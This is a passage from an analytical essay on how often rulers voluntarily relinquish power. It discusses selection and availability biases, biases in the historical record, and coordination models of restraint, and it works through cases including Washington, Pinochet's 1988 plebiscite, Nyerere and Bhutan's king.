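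| European monarchs, 1000–1800 | 961 | Unknown | Probably below 5% (?) |
| Japanese emperors, traditional list | About 125 | Nearly half (?) | Unknown, but far below half (?) |

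## How famous examples distort the estimate

Cincinnatus, the Roman farmer who became dictator, and George Washington are probably the best-known people who gave up power. Examples like theirs can mislead in two ways. A list of rulers who gave up power leaves out those who kept it, so it can't show how often rulers give it up, even if the list is complete and accurate. Someone who tries to think of rulers of every kind avoids that mistake but may still get the proportions wrong, because some rulers come to mind more easily than others.

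### Choosing cases by their outcome

In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (1990), the political scientist Barbara Geddes took three respected arguments based on cases chosen for their outcome and tested them on wider sets of cases. Scholars trying to explain fast growth in developing countries, for example, usually studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. All five governments tightly controlled workers, so many scholars concluded that repressing labour helped an economy grow.

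Geddes scored labour repression in developing countries from 1 (free unions and fairly frequent strikes) to 4 (unions banned or wholly controlled, or severe violence against workers). She compared the scores with growth in income per person from 1960 to 1982. Within East Asia, repression accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in growth. Across the developing world it accounted for 7 per cent, and more repressive countries, if anything, grew slightly more slowly. Governments in slow-growing countries had repressed labour just as often, but the scholars had not studied them.

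The East Asian result shows how a researcher can choose cases by outcome without meaning to. Income per person grew by 5.2 per cent a year in East Asia, compared with 2.2 per cent in Latin America and 1.0 per cent in Africa, so choosing East Asian countries came close to choosing fast-growing ones. Someone who estimated how often leaders give up power by studying only American presidents, or only Roman dictators before 202 BC, would make the same mistake, because leaders in both groups normally left on time.

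The second argument came from Theda Skocpol, who studied the revolutions of France, Russia and China and argued that foreign pressure, such as defeat in war, had contributed to virtually all revolutionary crises. Geddes looked at Latin American countries with the social structure that Skocpol considered necessary for revolution, and found eight serious military defeats. Only one, Bolivia's in 1935, was followed by a revolution within 20 years. Mexico and Nicaragua had revolutions without a recent defeat.

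Geddes took this as evidence against Skocpol, but Sekhon (2004), in *Quality Meets Quantity*, points out that it only refutes the claim that defeat is always necessary or always sufficient. Revolution followed one defeat in eight, compared with about one in 18 of the 20-year periods without a defeat, or one in 34 with more countries included. Defeat may make revolution more likely, though the difference depends on one revolution in Bolivia. Sekhon still accepts Geddes's criticism of how Skocpol chose her cases, because comparing these rates requires including countries that had no revolution.

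The choice of final year distorted the third argument. The economist Albert Hirschman suggested that competing groups in Chile would eventually see that pushing up prices was futile, and that inflation would then come under control. His data ended in 1961, when inflation was 10 per cent, down from 33 per cent two years earlier. Geddes extended the series to 1972 and found no lasting improvement. Histories of rulers can also stop too soon. An account of Philip V of Spain that ended in the spring of 1724 would include his abdication but miss his return to the throne.

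### Cincinnatus and Washington

The examples of Cincinnatus and Washington, who both had a farm to go home to, don't establish that rulers give up power more readily when they have another life waiting for them. Antonio López de Santa Anna, who dominated Mexican politics for much of the period from 1833 to 1855, also had an estate he loved, in Veracruz. He retired there several times but kept coming back to power.

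Suppose that 21 of 300 rulers gave up power, and that 15 of the 21 had country estates. If 200 of the other 279 rulers also had estates, then 7 per cent of rulers with estates gave up power, as did 7 per cent of those without. If only 60 of the 279 had estates, the rates would be 20 per cent and 3 per cent. The 21 are the same in both cases, so studying them alone cannot show whether rulers with estates were more likely to give up power.

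Cincinnatus is also a misleading example because his fame makes a routine resignation look exceptional. According to Livy, he resigned on the sixteenth day of a six-month dictatorship in 458 BC, after rescuing a Roman army. Nearly every Roman dictator of the period resigned, and few could have stayed in office, so people who cite him tend to overestimate how much power he could have kept.

Washington and Cincinnatus are not independent examples, and each man's fame has helped sustain the other's. Washington's contemporaries compared him to Cincinnatus, and in 1783 officers of his army founded the Society of the Cincinnati and made him its first president. The Roman story may have influenced what Washington did, and it certainly influenced how people described it.

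### Why vivid cases seem common

Availability is the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. It often works, because examples of common things are usually easier to recall. But fame also makes examples easier to recall, and *Availability* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1973) tested what happens when the rarer things are the more famous ones.

In one experiment, people listened to recordings of 39 names, one every two seconds. Some recordings had 19 very famous women, such as Elizabeth Taylor, and 20 less famous men. Others had 19 very famous men, such as Richard Nixon, and 20 less famous women. One group wrote down all the names they could remember, recalling on average 12.3 of the 19 very famous names (65 per cent) and 8.4 of the 20 less famous ones (42 per cent). Another 99 listeners judged whether they had heard more men or more women, and 80 of them wrongly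 chose the sex with the more famous names.

In *The effect of increasing the memorability of category instances on estimates of category size*, Lewandowsky and Smith (1983) found the same effect with students in Toronto. Famous men made up 57 per cent of the names on one list, but the students' average estimate was 64 per cent. Another list had the same proportion of famous names, but each unknown name appeared three times, which made it easier to remember. The average estimate for the famous names on that list was 56 per cent, even though the students had been told to ignore repetitions. In another experiment, warning students that they would have to estimate the proportions made no significant difference.

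Later experiments with Canadian undergraduates also found that famous names seemed more numerous, but the effect ranged from fairly large (0.78 standard deviations) to very small (0.14). The best-powered replication tested a different task from the same 1973 paper, in which most people wrongly judged that letters such as K and R come first in a word more often than third. FORRT's *Availability*, a page in an online atlas of replications, reports that this 2016 study of about 2,900 participants found the same error, with an effect of 0.5 standard deviations.

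The evidence is weaker for the idea that these judgements are driven by the feeling that examples come to mind easily, rather than by the examples themselves. Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021) describes a meta-analysis that found a moderate effect of about 0.4, even after correcting for publication bias. Yet when researchers repeated 12 experiments on a large national sample, the one on ease of retrieval was the only one that failed to replicate. The mechanism is therefore in doubt, but a person who recalls a lopsided set of examples can misjudge a frequency whatever the mechanism.

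People also sometimes correct for fame. *Spontaneous Discounting of Availability in Frequency Judgment Tasks* reports that when people estimate how common a surname is, they stop relying on how easily it comes to mind if fame is an obvious explanation. Someone who thinks of Washington may likewise realise that he is famous partly because he gave up power, and put less weight on his example. But the paper gives no reason to expect this correction to be the right size for rulers.

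### How recall changes the proportions

Suppose that 7 per cent of rulers give up power, roughly Thorsen's figure for dictators who left voluntarily, and that people remember half of those rulers but only 5 per cent of the rest. Among 2,000 rulers, 140 give up power and people remember 70 of them. Of the other 1,860, people remember 93. Rulers who gave up power then make up 70 of the 163 remembered, or 43 per cent.

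If p is the true share of rulers who give up power, a the share of them that people remember, and b the share of the others that people remember, then the share of remembered rulers who gave up power is pa/(pa + (1 − p)b). For a given p, this depends only on the ratio of a to b. The values of a and b below are all invented, and p is 7 per cent throughout.

| Remembered among those who gave up power | Remembered among the rest | Share of remembered rulers who gave up power |
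|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 43% |
| 50% | 10% | 27% |
| 20% | 10% | 13% |
| 20% | 20% | 7% |
| 10% | 20% | 4% |
| 5% | 50% | 0.7% |

Someone who can name as many rulers who gave up power as rulers who kept it would be right to estimate that 50 per cent gave it up, if both kinds were equally memorable. If those who gave it up were 20 times as memorable, the true rate would be about 5 per cent. Without some idea of this ratio, we can infer very little about the base rate from the examples we remember.

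A share of 43 per cent among remembered rulers would not necessarily lead people to estimate 43 per cent. In the Toronto experiment without repetitions, famous names made up 85 per cent of the names students recalled, but the average estimate was 64 per cent, only a quarter of the way from the true share of 57 per cent to the recalled share. The students had just seen the whole list, though, and could use their general impression of it. Nobody has seen such a list of all the world's rulers, so people probably depend more on the few they can recall.

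The wording of the question also affects which examples people recall. "Has anyone ever given up absolute power?" brings Washington to mind, while "What do dictators do with power?" is more likely to bring up Stalin. Two people who start from these different questions can argue at length using accurate examples that were already selected by their outcome.

### Tyrants and quiet retirements

The 43 per cent depends on the assumption that rulers who gave up power are easier to remember, which may well be false. Hitler, Stalin, Mao and Pol Pot are far better known than almost any dictator who retired, and there are more books and films about mass murder and war than about handovers of power. If people more easily remember rulers who did not give up power, they will underestimate how often rulers do, as in the last two rows of the table.

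Few people outside Argentina remember that Pedro Aramburu gave up power. He took over the country's military government in November 1955, two months after the armed forces overthrew Juan Perón. He called an election for 1958, did not stand in it, and handed the presidency to Arturo Frondizi, although the government was thought to favour another candidate. Argentines are more likely to remember that his government shot rebels after a failed uprising in 1956, and that the Montoneros, a Peronist guerrilla group, kidnapped and killed him in 1970. The American Foreign Policy Council's table of exits also leaves out his retirement.

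Aramburu resembled neither the legendary Cincinnatus nor the historical one. His government barred Perón's party, probably the largest in the country, from the election, and the army overthrew the winner, Frondizi, in 1962. The generals as a group therefore gave up less than Aramburu did. But if a list of relinquishments includes Cincinnatus, who could hardly have kept power, it should also include Aramburu.

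Aramburu's case also shows that people can remember a ruler and still forget that he gave up power. Sulla, who also resigned, is much better known for publishing lists of enemies whom anyone was allowed to kill. If people remember half of the 70 relinquishers in the calculation mainly for something else, and count them as rulers who stayed, the apparent share who gave up power drops from 43 per cent (70 in 163) to 21 per cent (35 in 163).

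We therefore need evidence to tell which way the bias runs overall. A researcher could ask a few hundred people to name powerful rulers and say how each left office, then compare the answers with a full list such as Thorsen's. The results would probably differ between countries. Thorsen found that 35 per cent of the dictators whose reputations she could code were generally popular in their own country when they died, and many of them are probably little known abroad. Until someone runs such a test, it would be a mistake to adjust an estimate automatically, whether downward for Washington's fame or upward for Stalin's.

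### Who wrote the record

A complete list of rulers would remove the need to rely on memory, but somebody still has to establish why each one left. Rulers' own accounts are especially unreliable about this. Thorsen notes that most dictators, particularly military ones, promise when they take power that they will save the country and then step down. Some mean it, but the promise alone isn't enough to identify them. A ruler who is forced out also has reason to say he chose to leave, because that preserves his dignity and may protect his pension.

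Successors and admirers have their own reasons to improve the story. Livy wrote more than four centuries after Cincinnatus, for readers who already regarded him as a model of the old Roman virtues. Washington's early biographer Mason Locke Weems added the cherry tree story, for which there is no good evidence. Washington's departures are much better documented than Cincinnatus's, since Congress recorded his resignation from the army at the time. His motives are harder to know, because much of what people believe about his character comes from those who needed a founder to admire.

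Hostile writers can bias the record the other way by claiming that a ruler who gave up power voluntarily was forced out. A Christian writer did this with Diocletian, who had persecuted Christians. Biographers may also pay less attention to a voluntary exit if the ruler later committed crimes or died violently.

Newspaper obituaries are more even-handed, and Thorsen checked them for a general tendency to flatter dictators and found none. But her ratings of the dictators' motives correlate strongly (0.63) with their popularity at death. Obituary writers may have assumed that a beloved leader had good motives, or the public may have loved him because his motives were good. The sources almost always agreed, and differed substantially about only two dictators, in both cases about lifestyle. This agreement is reassuring only if the journalists didn't all rely on the same account.

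Leaving out the living, as obituaries do, has a clearer effect. Earlier in her research, Thorsen studied in depth a random sample of 20 dictators, living or dead. Four (20 per cent) had stepped down voluntarily: Lee Kuan Yew, Mahathir Mohamad of Malaysia, Jigme Singye Wangchuck of Bhutan and Amadou Touré of Mali. Touré seized power in 1991, introduced a constitution that limited presidents to two terms, and handed over to an elected government the next year, aged 44, without running himself.

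Of the four dictators in the sample who had left voluntarily, only Lee had died by the time Thorsen wrote. He was one of 15 who had died, which gives a rate of 7 per cent, the same as in her large dataset. The other three were among the five survivors, one of whom was still in power. A sample of 20 is far too small to settle the true rate, and the 95 per cent interval for the whole sample runs from about 8 to 42 per cent. But leaving out the living also lowered the rate in the Council's table, and people who retire at 44 or 51 tend to have a long time left to live.

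Thorsen's sample also lacks some dead rulers. She could not include 23 per cent of the dictators who met her criteria, or roughly 90 people, most of whom had ruled for less than a year or came from very small states. If none of them left voluntarily, the rate of voluntary departure would fall from 7 to about 5 per cent. If all of them did, it would rise to 29 per cent. The true rate is probably much nearer the lower figure, since rulers who last less than a year have usually been overthrown or were only caretakers, but nobody has checked.

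### What famous cases can establish

One well-documented case is enough to refute the claim that nobody ever gives up great power, as long as it passes the three tests of relinquishment. This is true however rare the case is and however it was found.

Washington came closer to giving up unchecked power in 1783 than when he left the presidency in 1797, since he could have stayed president only by standing for election again. In March 1783, army officers at Newburgh, New York, were angry that Congress had not paid them, and an anonymous letter urged them to defy it. Washington met the officers and talked them out of it. In December he resigned his commission to Congress in Annapolis. It is doubtful that he could have ruled the country by then, because most of the army had gone home and the thirteen states had their own governments and militias. But he had declined to use the army in March,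 when it was still assembled and angry.

A case like this can also help explain how restraint came about. Geddes considers cases chosen by outcome ideal for working out how a process unfolds and for suggesting possible causes, as long as researchers test those causes on other cases. One possible cause at Newburgh is timing. Washington refused before he had held supreme civil power, so he had no court, fortune or record of repression to protect.

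To test that idea, a historian could list all the commanders who won revolutionary or independence wars and record when each first had a real chance to rule. Oliver Cromwell in England and Agustín de Iturbide in Mexico took power, while José de San Martín gave it up in Peru in 1822 and later left for Europe. These men are famous too, so the list would also need commanders who are little known outside their own countries.

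According to the political scientist Jason Seawright, other scholars have disputed criticisms of case selection like Geddes's, and specialists in qualitative methods no longer give such criticisms sustained attention. *Insights and Pitfalls*, a paper on selection bias in case studies, also finds misunderstandings in the debate, but maintains that researchers should worry about this bias even if they don't want to generalise. The dispute is mostly about whether a few well-chosen cases can explain why something happened. Whichever side is right, estimating a base rate requires counting the rulers who kept power as well as those who gave it up.

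## Whether restraint depended on others being able to resist

When George Washington resigned his commission to Congress in 1783, the thirteen states had their own militias. Most Roman dictators stepped down at the point when their colleagues would have stopped working with them. If such leaders left because others could have made staying difficult or impossible, how often they left is weak evidence of what a ruler nobody can resist would do.

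### Limits that other people enforce

In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, Weingast (1997) treats a ruler's respect for rights as a problem of coordination among citizens. Suppose a ruler faces two groups, northerners and southerners, and falls if both resist but survives if only one does. He takes 4 units of wealth from the northerners and leaves the southerners alone. Resisting costs each group 1 unit. The southerners have lost nothing, so helping the northerners would only cost them, and the ruler can give them a share of what he took to make doing nothing more tempting. The northerners expect no help, so they give in.

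The outcome changes if each group expects the other to defend it. The southerners then give up 1 unit to help the northerners, because otherwise they would be alone when the ruler took from them. A ruler who knows this takes nothing, and nobody has to resist. Such a limit is self-enforcing, meaning the ruler obeys it because others would act together against a breach.

Weingast applies the model to England's Glorious Revolution. In the early 1680s Charles II drove his Whig opponents out of town governments with the help of their rivals, the Tories. His brother James II then turned on the Tories too, and in 1688 leading men from both parties invited William of Orange to invade. James fled, and the following year Parliament listed things a monarch must not do, which made it easier for both parties to recognise a breach.

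A written list of limits on power is not enough to secure restraint. *Democratization and Countermajoritarian Institutions* (Alberts, Warshaw and Weingast, 2012) estimates that democratic constitutions adopted between 1789 and 2005 had a half-life of just sixteen years.

The people who coordinate can also be the ruler's own staff. Dragu and Polborn (2013), in *The Administrative Foundations of the Rule of Law*, argue that human rights laws can restrain a government by shaping what its administrators expect of one another. An official whom the ruler orders to jail a journalist takes a smaller risk by refusing if other officials are likely to refuse as well, and a law that everyone knows makes that more likely. (It would matter less to a ruler who could use AI in place of officials.)

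A ruler may want other people to be able to remove him. Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, argues that a leader who can cheat his supporters without consequence will struggle to recruit them. Even a strong leader therefore benefits from a council in which his supporters can judge him. This gives ambitious people a selfish reason to accept limits, but the reason weakens once they no longer need help.

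### Elections as a signal to resist

Citizens can only act together against a breach if they know it has happened. Fearon (2006), in *Self-Enforcing Democracy*, a working paper later revised and published, shows how elections help with this. In his model, a ruler receives a fixed sum each year and decides how much to share with the citizens. Each citizen can then protest, at some loss to themselves, and the ruler falls if enough of them do.

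If everyone can see what everyone else received, the model has several possible outcomes. Citizens who expect others to protest against a greedy ruler will protest too, so the ruler shares. But if each expects the others to stay home, protesting is pointless, and the ruler keeps everything.

Citizens are worse off if each sees only her own share. A citizen who receives nothing can't tell whether the ruler has robbed the whole country or only her, so she doesn't know whether anyone would join her in protest. Fearon shows that if small protests also go unnoticed, the only possible outcome is that the ruler keeps everything.

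An election helps citizens coordinate protest against a ruler in two ways. Everyone knows the date, so a ruler who cancels the vote or blatantly rigs it gives all citizens the same signal at once. The result also pools what each of them knows about how well the ruler has governed. If he loses and refuses to leave, everyone knows that many others are dissatisfied and that this is the moment to protest.

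In Fearon's model, a ruler who loses an election leaves without any protest because he knows that people would protest if he stayed. A historian who found no protests might conclude that he left by choice. The absence of a visible threat is therefore weak evidence that a ruler was free to stay.

### Bargains between people who could fight

The political scientist Adam Przeworski explains elections as a substitute for fighting. In Fearon's version of his argument, two parties can share power through elections or fight for permanent control, and fighting destroys a fraction α of what they are competing for. A party that would win the fight with probability q accepts elections if its chance of winning them is at least (1 − α)q.

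Suppose a party backed by the army has a 90 per cent chance of winning a fight that would destroy a fifth of the prize. It accepts elections only if it has at least a 72 per cent chance of winning them. If it were certain to win the fight and the fight would destroy nothing, it would accept only elections it was certain to win.

*A Theory of Elite-Initiated Democratization, Illustrated With the Case of Myanmar* (Fearon and Francois, 2026) summarises an argument by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. In their account, a rich elite occasionally faces a real danger of revolution. The elite could promise to share more of its wealth, but everyone knows it would break the promise once the danger passed. It may therefore extend the vote, which gives poorer people a way to claim their share in later years, when they can no longer threaten a revolution.

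Fearon objects that this theory doesn't explain why anyone would hold elections, since a dictator with a middling income would choose the same taxes as the median voter. His objection doesn't affect the claim that matters for restraint, that the elite gives up power only because it would otherwise lose more. However, Treisman found that the theory fitted only about 5 per cent of democratizations.

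Fearon and Francois think that many autocrats face little danger from popular revolt and worry more about what a new government would do to them. These autocrats may still choose elections if democracy would bring aid, trade and foreign support, as long as they keep direct control of enough income that the new government would have to fight them to take it. Of 80 transitions to democracy since 1945, 39 took place under a constitution that the old regime had written. Some of the 39 may have been forced, because a regime can write the constitution and still leave under pressure.

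Myanmar's army let an elected opposition govern but kept the ability to take power back. The constitution it wrote in 2008 reserved a quarter of the seats in parliament for officers, required more than three quarters of the votes for any amendment, and kept three ministries under military control. Businesses tied to the generals gained from the foreign investment that followed. The opposition took office after winning three quarters of the unreserved seats in 2015, but the army took power back in February 2021, after the opposition won another landslide.

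*A Theory of Minimalist Democracy*, by Bidner, Francois and Trebbi (2015), models a state whose elite holds elections and respects the results even though citizens could never rebel. Rulers could therefore have reasons to accept a limit other than the threat of resistance from citizens.

### A ruler's choice in numbers

The effect of resistance on a single ruler's decision is easier to see in a small model. Staying in power is worth S to him if it succeeds. Resistance succeeds with probability p, and in that case he suffers a cost C. Leaving is worth L. If he tries to stay, he can expect (1 − p)S − pC, so he leaves when

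p > (S − L)/(S + C).

With S = 10, L = 4 and C = 5, the threshold is 6/15, or 0.4. He leaves if he thinks resistance has more than a 40 per cent chance of succeeding. The other rows of the table change one value at a time.

| The ruler's situation | S | C | L | Leaves when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 | 5 | 4 | 0.4 |
| Overthrow would probably mean death | 10 | 20 | 4 | 0.2 |
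| A safe and honoured retirement | 10 | 5 | 7 | 0.2 |
| Probable prison or exile after leaving | 10 | 5 | −2 | 0.8 |
| Leaving as bad as being overthrown | 10 | 5 | −5 | Never leaves |
| Prefers retirement to power | 10 | 5 | 11 | Leaves at any p |

When p is zero, a ruler leaves only if L is greater than S. He might value leaving that much for reasons that don't depend on anyone being able to remove him, such as being tired, wanting to keep a promise or believing that his country would be better off.

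The model also shows why a base rate measured at one level of resistance may not hold at another. Suppose S is 10 and C is 5 for all of 100 rulers, and leaving is worth 11 to five of them, 7 to another 25, and 4 to the remaining 70. All 100 leave if p is 0.5, 30 leave if p is 0.3, and only five leave if p is zero. A researcher who used the rate at 0.3 to predict how many would leave if nobody could resist would predict 30, six times the actual number.

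Stronger opponents don't always make a ruler more likely to leave, because people who could overthrow him might also punish him after he leaves. If p rises from 0.3 to 0.5 but L falls from 4 to 0, the threshold rises to 0.67 and the ruler stays. He may also crush the opposition first. In a model by Egorov and Sonin, a strong opposition makes both competitive elections and repression more likely.

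A ruler acts on his own estimate of p, which can be badly wrong. Louis-Philippe of France wrongly thought he could safely refuse a small reform in 1848. For each case, a historian therefore has to ask who held arms, money or votes, whether those people could credibly have resisted, and whether the ruler conceded before they tried.

### Chile in 1988

Augusto Pinochet had ruled Chile since the coup of 1973. Under the constitution his regime adopted in 1980, the commanders of the armed forces and the national police would name one candidate for another eight years as president, and voters would approve or reject that candidate in 1988. If voters rejected the candidate, Pinochet would stay for about another year while the country prepared a competitive election. The commanders named Pinochet, and on 5 October 1988 he lost by 56 per cent to 44.

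The government was slow to admit that Pinochet was losing. Early official figures, from a small share of polling stations, showed him ahead. But the opposition had collected polling station results for its own count, and around midnight a leading conservative politician, Sergio Onofre Jarpa, acknowledged on television that the No side was winning. When the air force commander, Fernando Matthei, arrived at the presidential palace for a meeting, he told reporters that the No side seemed to have won.

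According to Matthei's later account and declassified US intelligence reports, Pinochet asked the other commanders that night to give him extraordinary powers. Matthei refused, as did the heads of the navy and the police. The government conceded in the early hours.

Pinochet still commanded the army, by far the largest of the services, so he might have won if he had acted alone. But he would have had to break his own constitution after millions of people had heard that he had lost, with the navy, the air force and the police opposing him or standing aside. The opposition had few weapons, but its count of the votes mattered because it showed the commanders, and everyone else, the result. This is close to the role that Fearon gives elections, except that three officers coordinated rather than a crowd.

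If those accounts are right, Pinochet tried to stay and gave way when the other commanders refused, so he fails the third test of relinquishment, that nobody forced the exit. Some of his supporters deny that he ever meant to overturn the result, and the most detailed accounts of the meeting come from a man who had reason to be proud of his part in it. But even if Pinochet had said nothing that night, the other commanders could still have resisted an attempt to stay.

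The three commanders have a better claim to restraint than Pinochet. They could have signed and kept their share of power, but they declined. They also had selfish reasons to decline, since a crackdown might have failed and they would have shared the blame.

Leaving was also fairly safe for Pinochet. He remained president until March 1990 and army commander until 1998, and a law gave the armed forces 10 per cent of the state copper company's export sales. An elected government could not easily take that money away, which is the kind of protection Fearon and Francois consider necessary. In the model's terms, L was high, so the refusal of three colleagues may have been enough to make him leave, though it would not have moved a ruler who expected prison.

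### Julius Nyerere's retirement in 1985

Julius Nyerere led Tanzania from independence in 1961 and stepped down as president in 1985, aged 63. The country experts Thorsen interviewed agreed that he could have stayed for many more years. There were only a few of them, judging a hypothetical three decades later, but other facts support their conclusion.

Tanzania had only one legal party, and Nyerere controlled it. His policies passed in radical form with little discussion. In 1967 he banned leaders from drawing more than one salary, which angered many people in his government. He later forced farmers into collective villages, which turned more people against him than any other policy. He stayed in power after both decisions, so neither group seems to have been able to stop him.

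Farmers would have found it especially hard to act together. In 1960 about 95 per cent of the country's 10 million people lived in the countryside, where communications were poor. The country had only 4,000 television sets and 3,000 kilometres of railway, while Germany, which is less than half the size, had more than 30,000 kilometres. Thorsen uses these figures to argue that a selfish ruler would not have built his support on poor farmers, because they could not have threatened him. The figures also suggest that p was low, although they date from 25 years before he left.

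The army was a more serious potential threat. Soldiers mutinied in 1964, and Nyerere needed British troops to stop them. He then rebuilt the army with close ties to his party. Thorsen finds no sign that the army was a major threat to Nyerere, but thinks it might have been able to remove him if soldiers had become dissatisfied.

By 1985 Tanzania's economy was in ruins and the country badly needed money from foreign donors. Western governments were increasingly unhappy with Nyerere's policies. Donors could make governing harder, but they could have accepted a change of policy without a change of president. Nyerere admitted that his policies had failed and said that someone else should take over. Economic failure probably made power less attractive to him, which lowers S in the model without raising p.

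Nyerere appears to have stepped down before anyone organised to remove him. He had little to fear from retirement, because he was still popular and could choose his successor. He picked Ali Hassan Mwinyi, a Muslim from Zanzibar who favoured reform. Thorsen argues that this choice served the country and the union with Zanzibar and was not meant to protect Nyerere.

She counts the exit as voluntary, but it was gradual. Nyerere remained chairman of the ruling party until 1990, and the party stood above the government. Still, in 1986 his successor, Mwinyi, reached an agreement with the International Monetary Fund, whose conditions Nyerere had resisted for years. A figurehead would probably not have done that, so much of the effective power seems to have passed to him in 1985 and the rest in 1990.

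### Bhutan's king and his reluctant subjects

Jigme Singye Wangchuck became king of Bhutan in 1972, aged 16, and ruled with few formal limits. In 1998 he stopped heading the government, let the National Assembly elect the ministers, and pressed it to accept the power to remove a king by a two-thirds vote. In 2001 he ordered work to begin on a constitution. In December 2005 he announced that the country would hold parliamentary elections in 2008 and that he would abdicate. In December 2006, aged 51, he handed the throne to his son.

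Many Bhutanese wanted their king to keep ruling, and people asked him to do so at public meetings about the draft constitution. Some pointed to the disorder that elected politicians had brought to neighbouring countries. The king commanded the army, no organised movement inside the country was close to forcing him out, and he had begun the reforms years before he left. He had to persuade citizens to accept a limit on the ruler, whereas in Weingast's model citizens coordinate to impose one.

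But the group most likely to resist the king had already gone. In 1990 Nepali-speaking people in the south protested against laws on citizenship and culture, and some demanded democracy. Over the next few years about 100,000 of them fled or were driven out, a large share of a population well under a million, and most ended up in refugee camps in Nepal. By the time the king gave up power, his government had removed many of its opponents, so the electorate was unusually loyal. The party that won 45 of the 47 seats in 2008 was led by one of his former prime ministers, and its only rival was also royalist.

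The king also had reasons to worry about the future. India, on which Bhutan depended for money and protection, had absorbed the neighbouring kingdom of Sikkim in 1975 after unrest against its ruler. Maoist rebels had been fighting Nepal's monarchy since 1996, and in April 2006 mass protests forced its king to give up direct rule. Bhutan's king might have concluded that a constitutional throne was the safest to leave to his son. If so, he was responding to resistance he expected in 20 years, though no one in Bhutan had yet threatened it.

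The king gave up a great deal of power, but his family kept the throne, and the monarchy kept command of the army, some powers of appointment and great prestige. The elected government runs the country, kings must now retire at 65, and parliament can start a process to remove a king, subject to a referendum.

### Four shorter cases

| Ruler | Who could resist | Was a threat credible? | Did he move before it came? |
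|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, 1783 | States with militias and the power to tax; his own unpaid soldiers were going home | Yes, against any attempt to govern the states by force | Yes |
| Sulla, 79 BC | Few people, since he had killed or ruined his main enemies and settled his veterans across Italy | Weakly | Yes |
| Diocletian, 305 | Galerius, his junior colleague, who had an army | Disputed; he had also been seriously ill | Unclear |
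| Juan Carlos, 1976–78 | Officers loyal to Franco's system; strikers and opposition parties | Yes, from both sides | Partly, since strikes had already begun |

Sulla had the least to fear of the four. He had marched on Rome twice, and tens of thousands of veterans owed him their land. Their loyalty probably also made retirement safer, since prosecuting him might have threatened their farms. His case therefore fits the model without assuming unusual virtue, because L may have been very high even though p was low.

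Strikers and opposition parties could make it hard for Juan Carlos to continue Franco's system, but the officers who could have overthrown him mostly wanted to preserve it. Some of them attempted a coup in 1981, which he opposed. Other people's ability to resist pushes a ruler toward restraint only if those people want restraint.

### Rulers who had shown their strength

Two studies of dictators help test whether a handful of cases are typical. Sudduth and Bell (2018), in *The Rise Predicts the Fall*, examined 773 leaders who took control of non-democratic governments between 1950 and 2016. They argue that a leader who overthrows an entire regime shows potential rivals how strong his supporters are. In their data, 139 leaders came to power this way: 108 by a coup that changed the regime, 27 by rebellion and four by protest.

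These leaders were three to five times less likely to be forced out than leaders who took over in a reshuffle of the existing elite. For about eight or nine years, they were better protected against rebellions, protests and coups by outsiders, but not against assassins, foreign armies or members of their own circle.

If rulers leave mainly because others can resist, leaders who had overthrown a regime should have been less willing to go during their safest years. Sudduth and Bell conclude that these leaders were more likely to resign voluntarily, which would be evidence against the claim, but their statistical results only partly support this conclusion. As a group, these leaders did not differ significantly in voluntary resignations from those who took office according to the rules.

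The difference appears only among the 31 leaders who came to power by rebellion or protest. In their first year, their odds of resigning rather than staying in power were about six times those of leaders who entered by the rules, but the estimated gap disappears after a little more than four years. Leaders who staged a regime-changing coup, a much larger group, were if anything less likely to resign early than those who entered in a reshuffle.

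Sudduth and Bell also use "voluntary" broadly, counting any unforced exit through an election or a selection by the regime, so the term covers 378 of the 773 leaders, or 49 per cent. Using a stricter definition, Thorsen found that dictators who had been rebels or prisoners were the least likely to step down voluntarily, and that those with a military background were the most likely. The two studies may disagree because some rebel leaders leave soon after victory, when an interim government ends, while those who stay longer tend to keep power.

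### Were principled dictators only the most constrained?

Nyerere may have left office because of his principles, or he may have seemed principled because his party and supporters limited what he could do. Thorsen tested this with an index of how far a dictator had concentrated power in his own hands, for instance by personally controlling the armed forces and appointing officials for their loyalty. She compared it with her own scale of motives, which runs from 0 (purely selfish) to 3 (highly ideological).

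A study of 239 dictators found that those who had concentrated more power tended to be more selfish. Its estimates imply an average motive score of about 2.3 at the bottom of the power-concentration index and 1.1 at the top, where lower scores mean more selfish motives. Dictators who had concentrated less power, and so were more constrained, were also more likely to step down voluntarily.

Thorsen thinks rulers' motives explain the constraints on them more than the reverse. A ruler can inherit a party regime but has to build a personal dictatorship himself. Someone who wants power for its own sake keeps centralising it, while someone who wants to carry out a programme stops when he has enough power to do so. Several of the ideological dictators she studied in depth could have centralised power much further than they did.

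This argument is partly theoretical, as she acknowledges, but one of her results offers some support. If constraints made dictators principled, those who took over from a tightly constrained ruler should have been more principled. In her data, how concentrated power was under the previous dictator doesn't predict his successor's motives, after controlling for how concentrated it was under the successor. The estimate is close to zero but imprecise, so it is compatible with a fairly large effect in either direction.

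The constraints might also affect her measure of motives. A dictator whose colleagues keep him from looting the treasury gives obituary writers less evidence of greed, so he may look more principled than he is. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would need cases in which a constraint disappeared for reasons unrelated to the ruler, such as the accidental death of a powerful rival. If dictators who had seemed principled then began to concentrate power, constraint probably explains much of their earlier restraint.

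### What would count against the claim

A critic could object that no case could disprove the claim that rulers leave only when others can resist. Every ruler depends on somebody, so after any voluntary exit a historian can find a general, a donor or a crowd that might have resisted. Thorsen remarks that Tanzania's army might have been able to remove Nyerere if it had been dissatisfied, but that is true of nearly every army. If that possibility is enough to support the claim, the claim fits every exit and can't be used to predict when one will happen.

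The objection defeats that version of the claim. A weaker version, that rulers are more likely to leave when other people have more capacity to resist, can be tested. Coders who don't know whether each ruler left could score the opponents' capacity to resist year by year, using only evidence from before the ruler left or stayed. If rulers with the weakest opponents left as often as the others, the claim would be wrong. Thorsen's finding on concentrated power supports the claim, as do the cases of presidents who gave up on a third term only after protests or a revolt in their own party. The early resignations of former rebels are weak evidence against it.

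A single case could also refute the stronger claim that nobody leaves without a credible threat. It would need a ruler who met all of these conditions:

- The army, the police and the ruling party were obeying orders, and there is evidence of this from before the exit.
- Nobody with the means to remove the ruler was asking for it or preparing it, at home or abroad.
- The ruler was healthy and did not expect to lose power soon.
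- Effective power went to people whom the ruler could not control.

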